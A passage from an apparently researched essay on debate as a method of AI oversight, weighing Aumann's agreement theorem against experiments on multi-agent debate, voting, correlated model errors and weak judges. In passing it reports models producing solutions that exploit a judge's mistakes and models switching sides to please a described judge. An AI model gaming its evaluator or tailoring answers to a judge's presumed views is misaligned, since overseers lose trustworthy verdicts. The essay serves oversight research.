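Hellman uses present beliefs because different priors may no longer matter once the reasoners have received information. In his example there are eight states. A starts out thinking states 7 and 8 are more likely than the others, and B starts out thinking states 5 to 8 are three times as likely as states 1 to 4. A then learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}, and B learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Whichever set each learns, they consider all the states in it equally likely. Their beliefs are now the same as if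 both had started by considering all eight states equally likely, so the agreement theorem applies to them.

More information can only reduce the prior distance, and enough of it brings the distance to zero. Hellman and Samet showed that, for two reasoners and $D$ states, it is sufficient for the number of A's cells plus the number of B's cells to reach $D$ plus the number of cells in the meet. Some common prior then fits both reasoners' beliefs. Suppose there are two states, and A gives the first a probability of 80% while B gives it 20%. They have one cell each, and the condition requires a total of three. If A learns which state is true, A has two cells and the total is three. A's beliefs no longer depend on A's old prior, so B's prior can serve for both.

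Hellman's results and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* both show that there are still limits on what can happen when priors differ. But whether two priors are close depends on how one measures closeness. Bach and Perea, in *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, give each reasoner a ranked list of priors, where later priors are used for events to which the earlier ones assign zero probability. If two such lists differ even slightly at any level, completely opposed posteriors can be common knowledge. Two debaters might therefore seem to share a prior on every ordinary question, yet disagree completely when something happens that both had ruled out.

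### How much communication agreement would take

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, tries to extend Aaronson's bound on communication to reasoners with different priors. The framework has $N$ agents, who may be people or AI systems, and $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states and a quantity for the agents to estimate. Each agent has its own prior. They announce estimates until, on every task, all of them are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, except with total probability $\delta$ (which here is a chance of failure, not a prior distance). According to the main theorem, this takes at most on the order of

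$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. For one task and two agents, that becomes $D+1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$.

Aaronson's bound for a common prior has no term for the number of states, $D$. The bound for different priors does, and $D$ can be enormous. A question that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ states. The $D$ term comes from the first stage of the proof, in which the agents talk until their information is fine enough to meet Hellman and Samet's condition. They then adopt the resulting common prior and continue as in Aaronson's protocol.

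However, the first stage doesn't always work. The proof assumes that as long as two agents disagree, a message will soon surprise one of them and refine its information. Suppose again that there are two states, that A gives the first a probability of 80% and B gives it 20%, and that neither has any private information. Each can predict exactly what the other will say, so no cell ever splits and the disagreement lasts forever. The theorem is therefore false as stated for some priors. Agreement does follow if the agents share all their private information and that information settles the question, because their priors then no longer matter.

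Nayebi also proves that, for some problems, any protocol needs at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. The construction uses a common prior, so this requirement does not come from disagreement about priors. Because the communication required grows with the number of tasks, Nayebi advises aligning AI systems on a short list of objectives. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, adds a bound for protocols that change beliefs gradually and first build a common prior in a particular way. This bound contains the term $D\nu$, where $\nu$ is a minimum distance between the agents' priors. That version also shows how quickly the guarantees weaken when agents have limited computing power and must be hard to tell apart from true Bayesians. For two agents with a common prior who need only come within 50 points of each other half the time,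 the upper bound is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits, though agreement may not actually take that long.

Debate needs neither a common prior nor agreement between the debaters. The complexity results on debate assume nothing about what the debaters believed beforehand, and when Alice miscounts the primes, the verdict against her is just as correct if she never concedes. Nayebi treats debate as a special case of this framework, with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$, and so claims that it needs exact agreement but no common prior. But Nayebi's own summary of the 2018 proposal describes a game that locates the disagreement without having to resolve it, since play continues until the problem has been narrowed down to "a few bits of disagreement".

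Debaters may well agree when both play optimally, but a judge can reach a correct verdict even if they never agree on anything. In that game, only the judge's final check has to be exact. Nayebi's lower bound on agreement therefore applies to methods that need a person and an AI system to end up with the same estimates, not to debate.

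## Whether language models have priors, beliefs and private information

Aumann's theorem is about reasoners who have a prior, receive private information and arrive at posteriors. A language model has weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible outputs. To ask whether premises 1 to 3 of the argument against debate are true of two AI debaters, we have to decide what counts as a debater's prior, private information and posterior, and there is more than one reasonable choice.

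### Matching the theorem's terms to a model

| In the theorem | In a language model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | the weights, or the state of the model before training | the choice decides whether training text counts as evidence |
| Private information | prompts and documents that the other debater has not seen | debaters usually read the same material |
| Posterior | a probability the model states, the share of samples that give an answer, or the probability of the answer's token | these can differ from one another |
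| Common knowledge | the shared transcript | the transcript may not contain the debaters' opinions |

Konigsberg places the prior in the weights. Training data then only helps produce the prior, and two models trained on the same text can have different priors because they started from different random numbers. One could also place the prior before training and treat the text as evidence. Suppose model A's training text includes the retraction of a medical study and model B's does not. On Konigsberg's view, A and B have different priors and may never agree about the study. On the other view, A has private information, and B should take A's answer seriously.

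Gul doubted that people were ever at a prior stage. A language model was at such a stage before training, when its weights were random. But a model with random weights produces gibberish, so it is hard to say that it had an opinion about medical studies then.

A model's posterior is no easier to identify than its prior. A model might answer "yes" in 70% of samples and state 95% confidence every time, and neither number is obviously its posterior. A Bayesian who gave "yes" a 70% probability and wanted to be right would answer "yes" every time. Once a model has stated an answer, its token probabilities may mostly measure consistency with what it has already written. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, and read the probabilities that two open-weight models gave to the answer options. After a model stated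 an answer, the probability of that option stayed near its maximum and barely moved when another model argued against it.

Qian's experiment also bears on common knowledge. Qian instructed the models to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each turn. They reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies and only 10–19% of hostile ones, depending on the group. Yet each model chose the same option in its first and last answers at least 92% of the time. The instruction changed how much disagreement the models expressed but hardly changed their answers. So premise 3 can fail even when nobody rewards a debater for hiding its opinion, because a transcript full of objections may be poor evidence of the debaters' answers.

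### Two samples, two fine-tuned versions, two companies

Two samples from one model, given the same prompt, have the same prior and the same evidence. They differ only in the random draws that select each word, which are unrelated to the question. But a different early word can start a different line of reasoning, and one sample may find a step the other missed. The samples then resemble Hanson's reasoners who disagree because they cannot do all the calculations.

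Two fine-tuned versions of a model start from the same weights but receive different further training. Suppose a company trains one version on new results from a drug trial and trains another to sound more cautious. When asked about the drug, both may now answer "probably not" where the original model answered "probably". Only the first version's change is evidence about the drug, but the two answers look the same.

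Models from two companies differ in their training text, design and later training, and also by chance. Some of the text that only one model was trained on contains evidence about the world. A judge who sees only two conflicting answers cannot tell how much of the conflict comes from that evidence.

### The argument that models only pseudo-disagree

Konigsberg holds that two reasoners genuinely disagree when they share a prior but different evidence leads them to different posteriors, $q_A(\omega)\neq q_B(\omega)$. Two models pseudo-disagree about an input $x$ when their output distributions differ, $f_A(x)\neq f_B(x)$, or when two samples happen to differ. The argument that models can only pseudo-disagree is roughly as follows.

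1. An output distribution gives probabilities to strings of text, not to propositions about the world.
2. A model does not revise beliefs. When its answer changes during a debate, only its input has changed.
3. A belief belongs to a subject with a coherent view of things, and an output distribution is only a mathematical object.
4. Models have no private information about the world. Two copies with the same prompt have the same information, and two different models are different functions.
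5. So a difference between their outputs is not evidence about the world.

Step 1 is true, but for a yes-or-no question we can assign the proposition the probability that the model outputs "yes". This is awkward because models can be inconsistent. A Bayesian who calls a claim true must call its negation false, but a model may not, and then no single number represents its opinion. How often that happens varies with the model and the subject.

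Step 2 matters less than it seems to, because only the final probabilities need to match those Bayes' rule would give, and a system without lasting beliefs could in principle produce them. A Bayesian who forgot every opinion overnight and worked them all out again each morning from the complete evidence would announce the same posteriors as one who revised them one fact at a time.

As for step 3, the proof of the agreement theorem uses only averages over cells of a partition, so it doesn't require a subject. Collina and colleagues' result on calibrated predictors goes further by replacing the prior with a track record that anyone can check. Konigsberg considers the objection that models have internal representations that track truth, and replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. The comparison seems to help the other side, because we learn the temperature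 from thermometers, and if one shows 5 degrees and another 15 in the same room, we learn that at least one is wrong.

The obvious objection to step 4 is that training data is evidence about the world. The model trained on the retraction has something the other lacks, whatever we call it. Konigsberg would reply that the two models differ in how they turn inputs into outputs, and that this difference informs us about the models. *TRACE* suggests a better reply. Training makes a model continue text as its training text would, so the probability it gives a claim may depend on how often people repeated the claim and not on how well anyone supported it. A thousand web pages that copy one mistake can outweigh the single retraction. This makes a model's answer weak evidence on some questions, and perhaps misleading on a few, but doesn't stop it from being evidence. Its strength depends on how often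 the model is right.

### What a judge learns from two samples

Step 5 fails even for two samples from one model, the case that suits it best. Suppose half of all questions are easy for the model, so each sample is right 95% of the time, and half are hard, so each sample is right 55% of the time. The judge cannot tell the easy questions from the hard ones.

| The judge sees | Chance that the answer is right |
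|---|---|
| one sample | 75% |
| two samples that agree | 85% |
| two samples that conflict | 50% for each |
| the majority of three samples | 78% |

The judge can learn something about the world from whether the samples agree, because they agree more often on questions that the model gets right. The calculation does not depend on whether the model has beliefs.

Konigsberg grants that disagreement can indicate a difficult question and that extra samples may turn up a correct answer. These count, on this account, as facts about the model and as a "search strategy". There is something right in this. If the judge already knew the model's whole output distribution for a question, further samples would add nothing:

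$$I(Y;s_2\mid f(x))=0,$$

where $Y$ is the right answer and $s_2$ is a second sample. Each sample is evidence about the distribution, and the distribution is evidence about the world. But judges almost never know the distribution. For a judge who wants the right answer, it also makes little difference whether we call the gain searching or learning.

Voting among samples from one model can improve accuracy by a large amount. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) took five samples from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, all with the same weights, prompt and information. On arithmetic, a single sample was right 81% of the time, and a vote among the five was right 99% of the time.

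The best reply to all of this is that a model can make the same mistake every time. If a false claim is common in the training text, every sample may repeat it, and the judge will see perfect agreement. *TRACE* calls the region of familiar, high-probability answers the "modal basin" and points out that samples may agree because they fall in this region. Spread among samples is therefore a much better sign of careless errors than of ingrained ones.

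Konigsberg's argument about assigned opposition is also stronger. Two copies of a model that must take opposite sides will disagree whatever the answer is, so the judge can learn only from the evidence and arguments they present.

### When models exchange answers and revise them

In many experiments, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although it has no judge or assigned sides and is closer to a discussion. Two theories make opposite predictions about whether it helps.

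Choi and colleagues represent each model's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. The model chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight, and then adds one to an answer's weight every time a group member gives that answer. Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. On average three of the five will answer correctly, and the new probability of a correct answer is then

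$$\frac{3+3}{5+5}=60\%.$$

If four happen to be right, the probability rises to 70%, and if only two are, it falls to 50%. In general, with a total weight of $S$ and $n$ answers heard, a copy at $p$ moves on average to

$$\frac{pS+pn}{S+n}=p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The martingale result requires each model's belief to equal the average belief of the models whose responses it receives, as happens when identical copies all receive one another's responses. Discussion then changes the models' beliefs without making them more accurate on average.

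When evidence changes the probabilities of an ideal, calibrated Bayesian, it must on average raise the probability of whatever is true. This follows from the same formula used to show that cheap talk is useless. The copies' changes of opinion show no such tendency, so the copies are reacting to noise. They treat one another's answers as evidence about the question, but those answers mostly reveal how copies of the same model tend to respond.

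Copying also removes the benefit of voting. *PACE* (2026) proves this for a simple model in which, each round, every member of a group either keeps its answer or copies another member's, chosen at random. Average accuracy stays the same, but the answers grow more alike until everyone agrees. If three members are each independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time before any copying, but only 70% of the time once they all agree.

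Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion, that discussion beats the initial vote. In their theory, each response reflects an underlying concept, or way of understanding the question, and the models use Bayes' rule to infer the right concept from everyone's responses. They assume that responses are independent given the concept, and that at least one opening response fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept.

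For example, suppose one model gives a careful derivation that favours the right concept by 100:1, while four others give vague answers that each favour the same wrong one by 2:1. From even odds, the combined odds are 100:16, or 86% for the right concept. A vote would go four to one against it. In the theory of Choi and colleagues, the derivation would count as one answer among five.

So the two theories differ over whether a correct response has more influence than an incorrect one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) treats them as descriptions of different conditions, one neutral and one corrective. Discussion is corrective when something breaks the symmetry between the models. The simplest case is a correct response that the other models can recognise as correct. The system in the paper starts with one model and consults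 others only when that model's token probabilities show that it is uncertain.

A correct opening response is not enough, however. If the four vague answers had each favoured the wrong concept by 5:1, the combined odds would have been 100:625, and the group would have moved away from the truth. Hu and colleagues' argument requires the correct response to outweigh the rest, which their stated assumptions do not ensure. They acknowledge that independence may fail if models copy one another or share strong biases, and copies of one model usually share such biases.

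The experiments are closer to the neutral theory. Choi and colleagues tested five copies on seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly level from round to round, as a martingale would. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, with seven copies, discussion beat voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost six and tied one, though most of the differences were within sampling error. Gemini-2.0-Flash, generally the strongest model they tested, gained in all six of its comparisons, so better models may be better at recognising a good argument. But by the second round, in most groups either every copy was right or every copy was wrong.

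Later studies found the same pattern. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that discussion among three models improved little on their initial vote, and that unanimous wrong answers consistently became more common. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), copies of Qwen3-8B discussed 1,000 questions, abandoning a correct majority answer 15 times and correcting a wrong one 17 times.

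Neither theory includes a judge, and in the neutral one, models cannot check each other's reasoning. When a debate has a judge, the judge's ability to verify a step can create the asymmetry that Hu and colleagues have to assume.

### How far models share errors

Using models from different companies would help most if they made different mistakes. *PACE* gives a convenient formula for how much a vote loses when they don't. If the errors of $K$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, the models are worth about

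$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model determine the outcomes of prediction-market questions, and found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. By the formula, the three models are worth about one and a half voters.

Correlated errors also weaken the evidence from agreement. If two independent signals are each right 70% of the time, agreement raises the probability that they are right to 84%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, agreement raises it only to 74%.

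Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. On questions about Colombian law, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, and the best single model 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of questions, but this figure overstates what the models know, because with 15 models and a short list of options, at least one will often be right by chance.

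*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers many more pairs. In one pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has announced any connection between the two. Accurate models made more similar errors than inaccurate ones did. If this pattern holds as models improve, finding a second debater with different blind spots will become harder.

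Some evidence that models share errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. It concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. Two Bayesians with independent signals that are each right 70% of the time would have an error correlation of 0.84. The comparison with human forecasters is better evidence than the 0.77 alone, provided that the human studies measured errors in the same way on questions of similar difficulty.

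A shared error harms a debate most when neither debater can detect it. If both debaters have learned the same false claim, the one who should challenge it doesn't know it is false.

### Debaters who argue for what they already believe

When two copies of a model share an opinion and are assigned opposite sides, at least one must argue against that opinion. In 2025, Carro and colleagues tested whether arguing against its own belief makes a debater less persuasive. They took a model's belief to be its most common answer over five runs. o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated the 145 moral and opinion questions on which all four had given stable answers. Each model argued both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four had higher ratings, on a scale like the one used for chess players, when they defended their own belief. They were also more persuasive when defending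 it in consultancy.

Carro and colleagues read this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The judge may also have shared the debaters' opinions. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing, and the researchers infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. GPT-5-chat, comparing single arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, also rated arguments against a debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. If these better-rated arguments lost, the judge may have already favored the other side.

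If the advantage is real, it goes to whichever copy defends the model's usual answer, right or wrong, because two copies of one model have the same belief. Debate then tends to return the answer the model would have given alone, as expected from the argument against debate. The judge gains only if something else, such as evidence a debater can show, favours the true answer when the model's belief is false.

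Letting debaters choose their sides does not guarantee sincerity either. When Carro and colleagues described to the models a judge whose character suggested the opposite opinion, the models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched without the description.

Schwardmann and colleagues (2022), whose results the American Economic Association summarises, found a different effect in people. They studied debating competitions that assign sides at random. About 15 minutes into their preparation, debaters had become more convinced of the factual claims that supported their side. They had started to disagree sincerely, but their disagreement would not help a judge because it came from the random assignment.

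### Making debaters differ

A designer who wants two debaters to bring different things to a debate can give them different documents, use different models or assign them different personas.

Only the documents produce private information in Aumann's sense. If two copies of a model read different reports, they have a common prior and different evidence, which is very close to the situation the theorem describes. If their answers differ, that suggests one has read something the other hasn't. But a single copy could usually read both reports. In Shi and colleagues' maze experiment, two agents that each saw half of a maze did far worse than one that saw all of it. Splitting the material makes most sense when there is too much for one copy to read.

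Different models may bring different training evidence and different ways of reasoning. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had teams of three or four models solve puzzles about who is lying. The models' own reasoning strength and the diversity of the team mattered most, while the order of discussion and visible confidence scores mattered little. The earlier studies reviewed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) give more mixed results. In one, models from different families gained from a round-table discussion and copies of one model did not. In another, on when a model should decline to answer, weaker models benefited more from a different model's comments than from those of a copy playing a different persona, while the strongest model benefited more from the copy's comments. Mixing models also means the debaters are no longer equally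 strong, as they are in self-play, so a judge may side with the stronger debater instead of the correct one.

Personas are the easiest method, and they change what models write. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that a one-sentence description of an occupation substantially increased the variety of opinions in all seven models tested, and that adding more personas widened the range more than describing each in more detail. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also found more variety with personas, and still more when the designers mixed models. But *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gave models more than a thousand personas and compared their answers to personality and moral questions with those of about two thousand people. Most models' answers clustered more tightly than the human ones, and adding personas did not close the gap.

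Language models can give varied opinions and still make correlated errors. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) concludes from earlier work that assigning roles widens the range of hypotheses but does not by itself make errors less correlated. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between personas of one model that judged the same evidence. The correlation between an advocate and a domain expert was at least 0.67 on all six datasets. The correlation between a sceptic and an advocate ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, so whether a persona is nearly redundant or quite distinct can depend on the dataset.

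Even a low correlation between errors can mislead. A sceptic who rejects every claim and an advocate who accepts every claim never make the same mistake, so their errors have a correlation of −1, but listening to them teaches nobody anything about which claims are true.

*TRACE* describes assigning roles as a way to move a model away from its most likely responses. When the prompt specifies a role and a degree of contentiousness, a model can produce coherent arguments that it would otherwise hardly ever produce. It is not yet known when this simulated diversity has the benefits of real diversity.

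A designer who assigns roles without knowing the right answer adds no evidence about it. A role can only bring out information that is already in the weights and the documents, or that the model could work out from them. Assigning one should therefore help when a model can identify a flaw but its answers seldom mention it, and the judge can recognise the flaw once it is pointed out. If a fact is missing from the training text, or the model has learned it wrongly, a role won't supply it, though another model or document might.

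One can test whether roles help in a particular case by comparing copies that have personas with the same number of copies that don't. Choi and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. On school mathematics, five personas including a lawyer and an economist voted correctly 93.7% of the time, against 94.0% for five plain copies. On medical questions, a group that included a doctor and a psychologist reached 82.4%, against 79.4% for plain copies, and two rounds of discussion raised the persona group to 84.2%. The differences are small and come from only two benchmarks, but they go in the direction one would expect if a persona helps a model recall specialised knowledge and doesn't help with arithmetic.

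## What experiments show about when debate helps a judge

A vote among copies of a model can show how much the copies know between them, but not how much of that knowledge would reach a judge. To measure that, researchers have judges decide questions after a debate and compare their verdicts with those that judges reach in some other way. In most of these experiments the researchers assign the sides, so the transcripts reveal little about what the debaters believe.

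### A text that only the debaters have read

The early experiments used reading comprehension, in a design Julian Michael describes in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge has not. Each debater defends one of two answers to a question about the story and can show the judge certified quotations from it. In consultancy, there is only one debater, who is equally likely to have to defend the right answer or the wrong one. A judge who guesses is right half the time under either protocol.

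In experiments from 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers. Longer debates did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancy, but debates between copies of GPT-4 showed no advantage over consultancy. AI debaters did help in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, where human judges were right 88% of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60% without them.

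These results count against premise 5, that a judge learns only from lasting, sincere disagreement. Both debaters had read the same story and may have agreed completely about the answer, but the judge still learned because a certified quotation is evidence the judge can check.

Debate helps less when the judge has the same material as the debaters. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on such tasks and found that it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. Much of the gain in the story experiments may therefore have come from the debaters finding the right passage for the judge, rather than from testing one argument against another.

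### A critic that is better than the judge

In an experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with the proposed solution, and the judge had all the information the debaters had. The proposer and the critic were copies of one model, and the judge was a weaker model. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. The consultant defended its own solution, so it was never assigned a false one to argue for. Debate beat this fairer form of consultancy on three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1, and made no measurable difference on the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and on incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

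In June 2026 the same researchers added mathematics problems. The table gives the judges' scores, out of 100, from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence (consultancy) | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
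| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

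Debate significantly beats consultancy in the first five rows. But on mathematics, hearing the proposer defend its solution lowered every judge's score by 7 to 11 points, so part of debate's lead there comes from avoiding this harm. Compared with showing the judge the solution alone, debate's lead on mathematics falls from 15.5 points to 4.9 for the larger Qwen pair and disappears for the gpt-oss pair. The gains on logic and on code with the larger Qwen pair are still 15 to 19 points against this baseline.

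A commenter on the June results objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to a judge who answers "correct" and "incorrect" about equally often. The researchers responded by reporting plain accuracy. By that measure, debate beat consultancy by about 11 points in both logic rows, 8 in the first code row, and 2.5 and 5 in the first two maths rows.

Debate helped the judge in three of the original five pairings. Elasky and colleagues explain this by saying that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the reviewed cases where gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict on code, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of cases under consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges did so in at least 91% of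 cases after a debate. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether each matters separately.

Even the successful judges may mostly have followed the critic. Their scores after a debate were within three points of the critic's score. In a later analysis of the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably fall on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that the judge was simply accepting the critic's verdict. If they are right, asking the critic alone would give nearly the same accuracy. Conclusion 6, that debate adds nothing to asking one system, would then hold in a weaker form, because it would still help to ask the system a second time for a verdict on its solution.

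Asking twice is worthwhile because premise 1 is false. A Bayesian in Aumann's sense who could recognise the right solution would already know it, but these models solved 60–74% of the problems alone and classified solutions correctly 76–91% of the time. That difference exaggerates the critic's skill, because a critic that approved everything would be right about as often as the proposer. More computation of the same kind did not have the same effect, at least on code, where adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate.

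Because the critic was free to agree, its objections are some of the few sincere ones in these experiments. But neither debater could change its position after the opening, so we cannot tell whether their disagreement would have lasted, which premise 4 says is impossible. The judge didn't need the disagreement to last, since when Elasky and colleagues dropped the rebuttals and kept only the critic's opening, the scores of the three successful pairings did not measurably change and 94–99% of the verdicts stayed the same.

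Rebuttals made more difference in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), an experiment by the research group Arcadia Alignment. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, and a weaker model acted as judge and scored the results. The group then checked whether the highest-scoring solutions were correct. With no critic, choosing the programming solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, because those solutions exploited the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs.

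The same experiment includes a rare test of conclusion 6 that gave a solver without an opponent as much room to think as the longest debate had used. Debate did better on programming and logic, but the lone solver did better on proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from having a critic at all. With 28 questions, though, the group could not have detected a small effect.

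### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge's prior beliefs can matter as much as what the judge has read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges assessed factual claims, such as that homemade masks filter less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o with reference sources argued for and against each claim, and the judges could question them. The researchers ran 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, in which the consultant defended the truth about half the time.

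| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The two groups started almost equally accurate, so people's general views about the pandemic hardly affected how well they judged particular claims. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by seven points. Sceptics also improved after consultancy, and the difference between debate and consultancy for them could be due to chance.

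The ten-point lead of debate over consultancy depends on a consultant who is wrong half the time. From the breakdown that Rahman and colleagues give, one can work out that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth and in 37% when it defended a falsehood. If a consultant were right with probability $x$, the judges' accuracy would be about

$$0.374+0.465\,x,$$

which reaches debate's 70.1% when $x$ is about 0.70. A single adviser who is right more often than that would have served these judges better than the debate, provided that its sincere mistakes were no more persuasive than the falsehoods it had to defend. So the result counts against premise 5, because two copies of one model with assigned sides did inform the judges. It does not refute conclusion 6, which concerns a system that gives its own answer.

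Debate also left the judges less overconfident than consultancy did. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between their stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues had human judges assess only claims about COVID-19, and tested climate claims only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges told to imitate the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached up to 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions.

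In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged a single debate or consultancy session on a subject such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. These percentages are consistent with 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but those judges started below chance, so guessing at random would also have improved their accuracy by almost nine points. Their final score of 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, and the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy is too small to rule out chance with groups of this size.

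Human judges did somewhat better in groups. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges talk to one another afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges had less to gain, because they probably knew many of the facts from training. Of five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief, and from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Two Bayesians who agreed on what the transcripts meant would have moved in the same direction, but these averages moved apart, which suggests that the judge interpreted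 the transcripts in light of its assigned belief. Some models did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Carro and colleagues told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it for strong reasons, so the results partly measure how a model weighs two instructions.

### Two models that start with different answers

A debate between different models could also help if each catches mistakes the other misses. Chen and colleagues ask whether the messages in such a debate add anything to the models' initial answers. Their models had to decide whether a response by GPT-4 contained an error. If a judge could always pick the right model whenever either was right, the better model's errors would fall by 18% to 77%, depending on the pair and the task. That range is less impressive than it looks, because the same judge would cut a model's errors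 by 50% if the model were paired with a coin, which is right on half of any model's errors on a yes-or-no question.

A real judge gains far less, and the gain depends on the protocol the models follow. Chen and colleagues compared three protocols over ten runs, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as debaters and GPT-4o-mini also as judge. The scores are F2, which penalises missed errors more than false alarms.

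| Protocol | Score |
|---|---|
| Better model alone | 81.0 |
| Each tries to win for an assigned side | 62.1 |
| They try to reach a consensus | 82.1 |
| They try to supply what the other missed | 83.5 |

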